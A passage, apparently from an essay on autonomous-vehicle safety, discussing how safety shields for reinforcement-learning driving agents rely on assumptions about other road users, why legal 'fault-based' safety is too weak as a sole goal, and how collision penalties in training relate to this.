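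Engineers can make a shield more defensive by having it assume less about how other agents behave. Suppose a self-driving car needs to turn left in front of an oncoming car that is 100 metres away, where the limit is 50 km/h. If the shield assumes that the oncoming car obeys the limit, the self-driving car has 7.2 seconds to complete the turn. If the shield allows for speeding by 20%, the self-driving car has about 6 seconds, so it will sometimes wait when it could have turned. The extra waiting is modest, and the shield now covers a common violation. Allowing for any oncoming car to swerve would cover a rare but disastrous violation, but it would bring the self-driving car to a halt on most roads.

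Another objection is that following the rules can conflict with avoiding harm. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) describes exceptional situations in which safety is in tension with the rules of the road. For example, a car might cross a solid line to give a fallen cyclist more room. A fault-based notion of safety gives little guidance in such cases because it measures the car's behaviour against the rules.

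Legal safety also depends on assumptions that are not matters of law. In their tests, Pek, Koschi and Althoff limit the acceleration of pedestrians to 0.6 m/s², so a pedestrian who is standing still can move at most 1.2 metres in two seconds. Like the walking speed assumed in the tests with delayed sensors, this limit is too low for a running child, and it is hard to argue that the child is at fault when the assumption is wrong.

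These objections show that legal safety is too weak to be a self-driving car's only goal, but it is a reasonable guarantee for a shield to provide. The agent can still be trained to avoid collisions that the shield does not rule out. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff subtract 100 points from the agent's reward for every collision, whoever caused it, so the agent has a reason to avoid collisions caused by other drivers too. Whether it learns to do so depends on its training data. Five hours of ordinary motorway traffic contain few drivers who swerve or run into the car ahead, and the other cars replay recorded drives, so they cannot react to the agent.
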